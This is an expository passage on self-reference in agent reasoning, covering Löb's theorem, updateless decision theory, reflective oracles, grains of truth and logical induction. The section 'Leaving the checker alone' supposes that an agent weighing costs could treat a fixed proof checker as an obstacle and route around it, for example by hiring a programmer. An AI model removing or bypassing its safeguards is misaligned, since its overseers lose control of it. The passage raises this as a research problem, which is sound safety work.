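One could also look for an agent to which Löb's theorem does not apply. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four assumptions that lead to the theorem when □ means "the agent believes" or "the agent knows": Necessitation, Distribution, Introspection and the existence of self-referential sentences such as C. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include the first three and become inconsistent if we add self-referential sentences. For example, the usual logic of belief has an axiom that the agent does not believe contradictions. By Necessitation the agent believes this axiom, and so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction.

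Ahrenbach gives up Introspection, so the agent can believe φ without believing that it believes φ. Knowledge still implies truth and belief, and beliefs are still consistent. Two versions of the logic differ in a further condition on belief:

- Reasonable belief: the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
- Supported belief: the agent believes φ only if it does not *know* that it fails to know φ.

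This does not help the robot that acts on proofs, because its Introspection is a theorem of arithmetic, not an optional axiom. If T proves φ, a computer can check the proof, and T can prove that the check succeeds.

More seriously, these logics avoid Löb's theorem but are still inconsistent for the agents they are meant to describe. They keep both the principle that knowledge implies truth and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. The 1963 version of the knower paradox needs only these two assumptions and a sentence κ equivalent to "the agent does not know κ". It does not need introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent can form self-referential sentences, and κ is one of them.

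### Expected utility instead of proof

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this by considering agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, the first would not prefer to modify the second. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it later.

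Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned about its present situation. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. The predictor asks you for $10 on heads, and on tails gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, that agent would want to modify itself so that it would pay. A UDT agent pays without being modified, so it has no such motive.

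One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy, which gives a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy with self-modification therefore has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen all its responses never has to trust a later choice.

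UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time and has to rely on whatever it chooses elsewhere. This can go wrong. Suppose the agent has to press a green or a red button on two occasions, with no memory of its earlier choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it chooses red now, although green both times would be better. It would then have a reason to rewire itself. The main theorem states that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act, given five assumptions:

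- Limited self-modification: such an act changes exactly one response, in a different situation, and cannot force further self-modification.
- Fairness: the act is worth as much as an ordinary act that looks the same, if the agent would give the new response anyway.
- Coordination: the agent is certain that the response it would choose by itself in the other situation is also the best one in combination with its best ordinary act now.
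- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which acts this will lead to.
- Faith: the agent expects the response that comes out of its calculation to be at least as good as the best response it can now name.

Suppose the robot could rewire itself so that it always drops red boxes. Fairness implies that this rewiring is worth as much as an ordinary act now together with dropping red boxes later, which is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act and a later response. Faith implies that the robot expects to do at least as well as with that best combination if it leaves the later response to its own calculation. Coordination and the robot's knowledge of its procedure imply that it will use that calculation. So it gains nothing by rewiring itself.

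Demski and colleagues regard Faith as too strong. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The robot with theory T could not prove that its successor's proofs are right, and here the theorem assumes a similar confidence from the start, though nobody has derived a contradiction from the probabilistic version. However, the paper does not construct an agent with limited computing power that satisfies all five assumptions. The agent has to assign probabilities to facts about its own probabilities. A framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues allows this without contradiction but is not computationally feasible. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, can also handle such self-reference but does not yet support a suitable version of UDT. The paper describes its results as mathematical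 sketches and proposes to build on logical induction.

### Leaving the checker alone

An engineer might reply that the robot does not need to trust its successor's reasoning if one part of the system never changes. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that can install updates but must never overwrite a certain file. Each update must come with a proof that it is safe until the next update replaces it. The new update mechanism, including the proof checker, must be identical to the old one, which a simple text comparison can confirm.

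Each proof then covers only the period when one version is running, and no version has to prove anything about its successors' proofs. The engineers have to establish once, from outside the system, that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the logic is sound. The safety of the whole line of versions follows by induction. Löb's theorem limits what the system can prove about itself, but the system does not have to prove that the line is safe.

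The drawback is that the system can never improve its checker, though there is a partial workaround. The proof assistant Milawa lets a user replace the entire checker, given a proof that the old checker's rules could already prove everything the new one accepts. This proof compares one kind of provability with another and does not involve truth, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. The new checker can be faster than the old one but cannot prove anything new, which may not be much of a loss. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 review by John Harrison, who found no evidence that reflection had ever made an infeasible kind of proof feasible, though it sometimes saved a good deal of time.

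A fixed checker only controls what passes through it. A robot that can write programs for other machines could build a successor without using the update mechanism at all. If the robot acts only on proof, this is not dangerous, because it cannot prove that the other machine's proofs are right. It therefore does not build the machine, and goes without a useful assistant. An agent that weighs benefits against drawbacks may instead see the fixed part as an inconvenience and look for a way round it. Demski and colleagues therefore want an argument that an agent will not be motivated to remove its safeguards, even where its designers believe they have ruled out self-modification. The engineer's reply is convincing for the operating system, which can change only through its updates, but much weaker for an agent that can get new programs by other means, such as hiring a programmer.

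## Can agents that model themselves and one another do without levels?

A robot that judges its successor naturally belongs on a higher level, because the successor does not have to judge the robot in return. Two robots that play against each other have no such order. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. To choose well, the matcher has to model the mismatcher, who has to model the matcher. If agents may model only those on lower levels, each player has to be above the other, which is impossible. Nixon's and Jones's remarks about each other raise the same difficulty.

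Unlimited computing power does not help. If each player runs the other's program to predict its move, the matcher simulates the mismatcher simulating the matcher, and so on, and neither ever makes a move. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program stops. A player could then predict an ordinary program, but not in general an opponent who uses the same device. The player would need a stronger device to predict that opponent, and the opponent would then need an even stronger one to predict the player.

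### Level-k reasoning

Economists who study how people reason about each other often use levels anyway. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows some simple habit, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Each calculation refers only to the one before it, so there is no circle. If level-0 players always show heads, matching pennies goes like this:

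| Level | Matcher shows | Mismatcher shows | Winner if both are at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads | matcher |
| 1 | heads | tails | mismatcher |
| 2 | tails | tails | matcher |
| 3 | tails | heads | mismatcher |
| 4 | heads | heads | matcher |

Level 4 is the same as level 0, so the table repeats from there. A player gains nothing by thinking more deeply unless they know how deeply the opponent thinks.

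The drawback of this method is that each player assumes the other reasons one level below them. If both are at level 3, the matcher shows tails because a level-2 mismatcher would show tails, but the level-3 mismatcher shows heads. Only one player can be right about the other's level, since for both to be right, each would have to be exactly one level above the other.

People do often reason in this way. In a well-known guessing game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is about 50, so level-1 players guess 33, level-2 players guess 22 and level-3 players guess 15. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, many first guesses were near 33 or 22. Hardly anyone chose a number close to 0, the only guess that is still right if everyone makes it. Someone who guessed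 0 would have lost, so levels can be a good model of players who reason only a few steps ahead, but they are a poor model of a player who reasons as deeply as oneself.

### A forecast that comes true

Another approach, illustrated by the guess of 0, is to look for expectations that stay correct when everyone acts on them. A published forecast of an election or a price, for example, can change what people do and so make itself wrong. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under fairly mild conditions some forecast comes true even though people react to it.

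Suppose a city publishes a forecast of the share of residents who will drive to the centre on Saturday. The more traffic people expect, the fewer of them drive. If the forecast is p, let the share who actually drive be

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

Only 30% drive after a forecast of 60%, and 45% drive after a forecast of 30%. To find a forecast that comes true, we solve p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. If the city announces 40%, then 40% drive, so 0.4 is a fixed point of f.

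We can also reach the fixed point by levels. If we start with 60% and make each forecast the reaction to the one before, we get 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%. If people reacted more strongly, the series could swing back and forth forever, as the moves in matching pennies do. A fixed point would still exist as long as the reaction to a forecast p is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. At p = 0 the reaction cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1.

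Continuity is essential. Suppose that everyone follows the same rule: drive if the forecast is below 40%, and otherwise take the train. If the forecast is below 40%, everyone drives, and if it is 40% or higher, no one does. No forecast comes true, so the city as a whole behaves like the contrary agent.

Changing the rule at a single value fixes this. If the forecast is exactly 40%, each resident drives with probability 0.4, and at every other value everyone follows the old rule. A forecast of 40% is then correct, apart from chance variation.

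### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues use the same repair for programs that predict one another. Their programs can toss coins and can query a device called a reflective oracle. A query consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For a program that always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
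- If it is less than p, the oracle answers "no".
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of "yes".

M may query the oracle, even about itself. For example, M could ask whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

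1. If q is less than 1/2, then 1 − q is greater than 1/2. The oracle must then always answer "yes", so q is 1, a contradiction.
2. If q is greater than 1/2, then 1 − q is less than 1/2. The oracle must always answer "no", so q is 0, again a contradiction.
3. So q is 1/2. The program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at this value the oracle may answer at random.

The proof that one oracle can obey the rules for all programs at once treats the task as a forecasting problem. It starts with an infinite list of forecasts, which gives a probability of "yes" for every query and a probability of output 1 for every program. It then revises the whole list. Each program's new probability comes from its first step of computation. For example, if the program begins with a fair coin toss, its new probability is the average of the current probabilities for the two programs that could continue from there.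 Each query's new probability is 1 or 0 according to the rules, except that any value from 0 to 1 is acceptable when the program's probability equals p. A list that the revision can leave unchanged gives a reflective oracle.

The proof depends on the last clause. Without it, the revised answer would jump from 0 to 1 as a program's probability passed p, like the drivers' reaction at 40%. The clause allows every value in between, so an infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point.

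To play matching pennies, each player asks the oracle which of its two moves is better. Let a be the probability that the matcher shows heads, and b the probability that the mismatcher does.

1. Heads is the better move for the matcher if b is greater than 1/2, and for the mismatcher if a is less than 1/2.
2. If b were greater than 1/2, the matcher would always show heads. The mismatcher would then always show tails, so b would be 0.
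3. If b were less than 1/2, the matcher would always show tails. The mismatcher would then always show heads, so b would be 1.
4. So b is 1/2. By the same argument, a is 1/2.

Each program does what the oracle recommends, and all the randomness comes from the oracle. The result is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, players of this kind are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle obeys the rules for their queries. Each player treats the other as an ordinary part of the world, like a rock or a cloud, and neither needs to be on a higher level.

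### Can a learner's beliefs include the other learners?

So far the players have known each other's programs. A player who has to learn the opponent's strategy usually starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible strategies, and updates it after each round. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who repeat a known game forever come close to playing a Nash equilibrium if they choose the best reply to their beliefs and give the others' actual strategies some positive probability. They called the second condition a grain of truth.

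The condition is hard to meet for much the same reason that levels fail. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the prior covers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever". The best reply to such a prior is also of this form, so two such learners can each have a prior that includes the other's strategy. If we add "copy the other player's last move" to the prior, the best reply may no longer be in it. Typically a learner has to be more powerful than everything it considers possible, so it does not consider another learner like itself.

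Leike and colleagues solve the problem with the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with a given reflective oracle. This class contains all computable strategies. To belong to it as well, a learner has to do two things:

- It has to combine the predictions of every strategy in the class. This requires the probability of each possible next move, which it can find by asking the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Updating also requires the probability that the learner itself gave to the earlier moves. It asks the oracle about its own program, but only for a shorter history, so there is no circle.
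- It has to choose the best reply to its prediction. It asks the oracle to compare the moves, as in matching pennies, and the oracle breaks any tie.

They also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to its answers, although nobody can tell how close an approximation is. The program lists all queries. At stage k, it searches for rough answers to the first k queries that are consistent with running the programs in those queries for k steps. At stage k + 1, it refines these answers, or backtracks and tries others if no refinement works. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, and since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of refinements never fails. The program therefore returns to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers converge.

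The oracle cannot be much more powerful than this. If a program could use it to decide halting, the program could calculate the limit-computable oracle's answers instead of asking for them. It could then calculate the answer about itself and reliably do the opposite, which the rules exclude. The oracle can answer at random, which hides just enough information to prevent this.

Learning can still fail if the players do not know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails for ever and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, and each player could win them all by changing strategy. Neither does, because each has a prior that makes it almost certain that any deviation will reduce its winnings to zero for ever, so it never tests this belief. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The player picks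 a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it currently considers each one, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. If all players do this with suitable priors, the probability that each is playing close to its best reply approaches 1.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original case, where the players know the game and do not explore at random. They supplied a proof and explained how it avoids two earlier impossibility results.

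John Nachbar's result assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising strategy might well have made. A diagonal argument shows that the oracle's class does not meet this assumption. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in round t for what program number t would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic program in the list therefore makes a move in some round that this strategy would never make.

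The other result, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, concerns matching pennies with payoffs altered by tiny random amounts. A player randomises only if both moves seem exactly equally good, which almost never happens with such payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues reply that payoffs in their setting cannot be arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection within the theory, but the theory relies heavily on exact ties.

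A more practical problem is that all players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents but suggest it may suit the parts of a single mind. They apply a reflective oracle to Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its own later moves instead of planning them. At each step, it chooses the move that looks best if its later moves follow the prediction. With the oracle, the agent's resulting strategy is among those its self-model includes as possibilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a related oracle exists for agents that are part of the universe they are trying to predict.

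### Probability in place of truth

A fixed point can also give a language something close to its own truth predicate. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced such a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Instead of a predicate for "true", they add a symbol P for the probability of a sentence. P has to be coherent: for example, a sentence and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1, and equivalent sentences have the same probability. It also has to satisfy a reflection principle. For all rational numbers a and b,

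if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

So if φ has probability 0.7, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that the probability of φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower limits around 0.7. One liar-like sentence, λ, is equivalent to P(⌜λ⌝) < 1/2.

1. If P(λ) were less than 1/2, P would be certain of this by the reflection principle. But that is what λ states, so P(λ) would be 1.
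2. If P(λ) were greater than 1/2, P would be certain that λ is false, so P(λ) would be 0.
3. So P(λ) = 1/2.

The principle cannot make P assign probability 1 to the claim that P(λ) is exactly 1/2. If it did, P would also assign probability 1 to λ being false, and P(λ) would be 0. For any fixed positive distance, such as a millionth, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(λ) is within that distance of 1/2. But it assigns only probability 1/2 to the claim that P(λ) is less than 1/2.

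In models where λ is true, P(λ) is less than 1/2 by an amount smaller than every ordinary fraction, which is possible only if the model has nonstandard numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that P gives all its probability to nonstandard models, which contain numbers beyond the ordinary ones, although no single sentence of arithmetic expresses that such numbers exist.

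MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Coherent functions P that satisfy the principle exist, again by a fixed-point theorem. But the principle is stated from outside P, so some of the metalanguage remains. Suppose P also assigned probability 1 to its own coherence and to the principle. By the three steps above, it would then assign probability 1 to P(λ) being exactly 1/2, and therefore to λ being false. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives the stronger result that P cannot assign even a positive probability to the combination of its own coherence and such a principle.

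Other approaches have weaker or different requirements. Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) adapts Kripke's construction to probability. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that a theory could consistently include the axiom that everything it proves has probability 1. This axiom resembles a reflection principle, but the usual argument from Gödel's theorem does not apply directly because probability 1 does not imply truth.

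Probability does not always avoid Tarski's theorem either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that, for a suitably extended language, arithmetic cannot define a probability function that agrees with the truth about every sentence of arithmetic. If it could, "φ has a probability above 1/2" would define truth in arithmetic.

### Prices for sentences about prices

P's values are all fixed at once, and the existence proof gives no way to calculate them. A reasoner with a real computer has to start with poor estimates and improve them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On day n the reasoner buys and sells shares in φ at the price Pₙ(φ), while a slow theorem prover proves or disproves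 more and more sentences. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

This condition forces the prices to follow patterns before anyone has proved them. Suppose an efficient program generates one theorem a day, and the theorems have very long proofs. If their prices stayed well below $1, a trader could keep profiting by buying them and waiting for the proofs. So the prices approach $1, however late the proofs arrive.

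Now let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8, so that it is about its own price on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow". They prove that the price approaches 0.8:

1. Suppose the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days. χₙ would be true on each of them, and a trader could buy for less than 79 cents something worth a dollar.
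2. Suppose it were above 0.81 on infinitely many days. χₙ would be false on each of them, and a trader could sell worthless shares for more than 81 cents.
3. The same argument works for any limits around 0.8, so the price approaches 0.8.

On any particular day the price is either below 0.8 or not, so χₙ is either true or false. A trader who bought at 0.7999 and sold at 0.8 would seem to profit easily, but the definition excludes this trader. A trading strategy must be a continuous function of the prices, so it can change from buying to selling only gradually, over some range around 0.8. This limit on precision has the same purpose as the reflective oracle's freedom to answer at random.

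Logical inductors also learn their own current prices. If a price lies clearly between two limits, the inductor learns to be almost certain that it does, with an error that shrinks to zero over time. It also trusts its future prices, with a qualification for paradoxical sentences. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full account of the theory, gives the example that, conditional on the inductor later giving φ a probability above 95%, its present probability for φ is at least about 95%. The qualification applies to a sentence which states that its own future price will be below 0.5. Conditional on that price being *exactly* 0.5, the inductor rightly gives the sentence a very low probability. Conditional on the price only being extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5.

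This trust is weaker than the kind that Löb's theorem rules out for a robot that acts on proof. If the inductor's underlying theory is consistent, the inductor learns to be nearly certain on day n that no contradiction will turn up within, say, 10ⁿ steps. But the probability it assigns to "this theory is consistent" never approaches 1, because the theory cannot prove that sentence and the inductor does not become certain of anything unprovable. For a robot with a finite working life, near-certainty about a limited number of steps may be enough. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions, and that most of the guarantees come with no useful estimate of how long they take to hold.

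### What fixed points cost

Fixed points let an agent make statements that levels forbid. Two equal players can have correct beliefs about each other, and a single symbol P can apply to every sentence of the language that contains it. With levels, the players would have to reason at different depths, and the sentences would have to be divided among different predicates. The gain is incomplete because P cannot assign probability 1 to its own reflection principle.

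Agents that use levels are usually easier to compute. A level-k player only has to calculate a best reply k times, and the layered robot from the earlier example can work through its rules from the bottom up. No program can calculate a reflective oracle exactly, because another program could use that calculation to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Logical inductors are computable, but so slow that they are useful mainly as a theoretical standard.

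Fixed points also lose precision at the critical value. A higher layer can predict a contrary agent with certainty if the agent cannot read the prediction, but when the agent can read it, a fixed point can at best give the right probability. Suppose a robot carries a fragile box over a shortcut unless an oracle reports a risk above 1% that it will drop the box, and that it always drops the box on the shortcut and never drops it otherwise. The only consistent solution is that the oracle reports a risk above 1% in 99% of cases, and the robot takes the shortcut and drops the box in the other 1%. The accident rate is therefore exactly 1%, which the designer may have meant only as an upper limit.

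Finally, there may be several fixed points. If savers expect few withdrawals from a bank, few withdraw, but if they expect a rush, they rush to withdraw. Kripke's construction has a least fixed point, which avoids arbitrary choices by leaving sentences such as the truth-teller without a value, but a forecast or an oracle has to give some answer. When two robots meet in a corridor, they pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it, so one oracle makes both robots keep left, and another makes both keep right. A third makes each choose at random, so they collide half the time. Level-k players avoid this choice by starting from a habit. If level 0 keeps left, so does every other level. But the players must share the habit, just as the robots must share an oracle. If one robot consults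 an oracle that makes robots keep left and the other consults one that makes them keep right, they collide every time, even though each has a consistent model of both robots.
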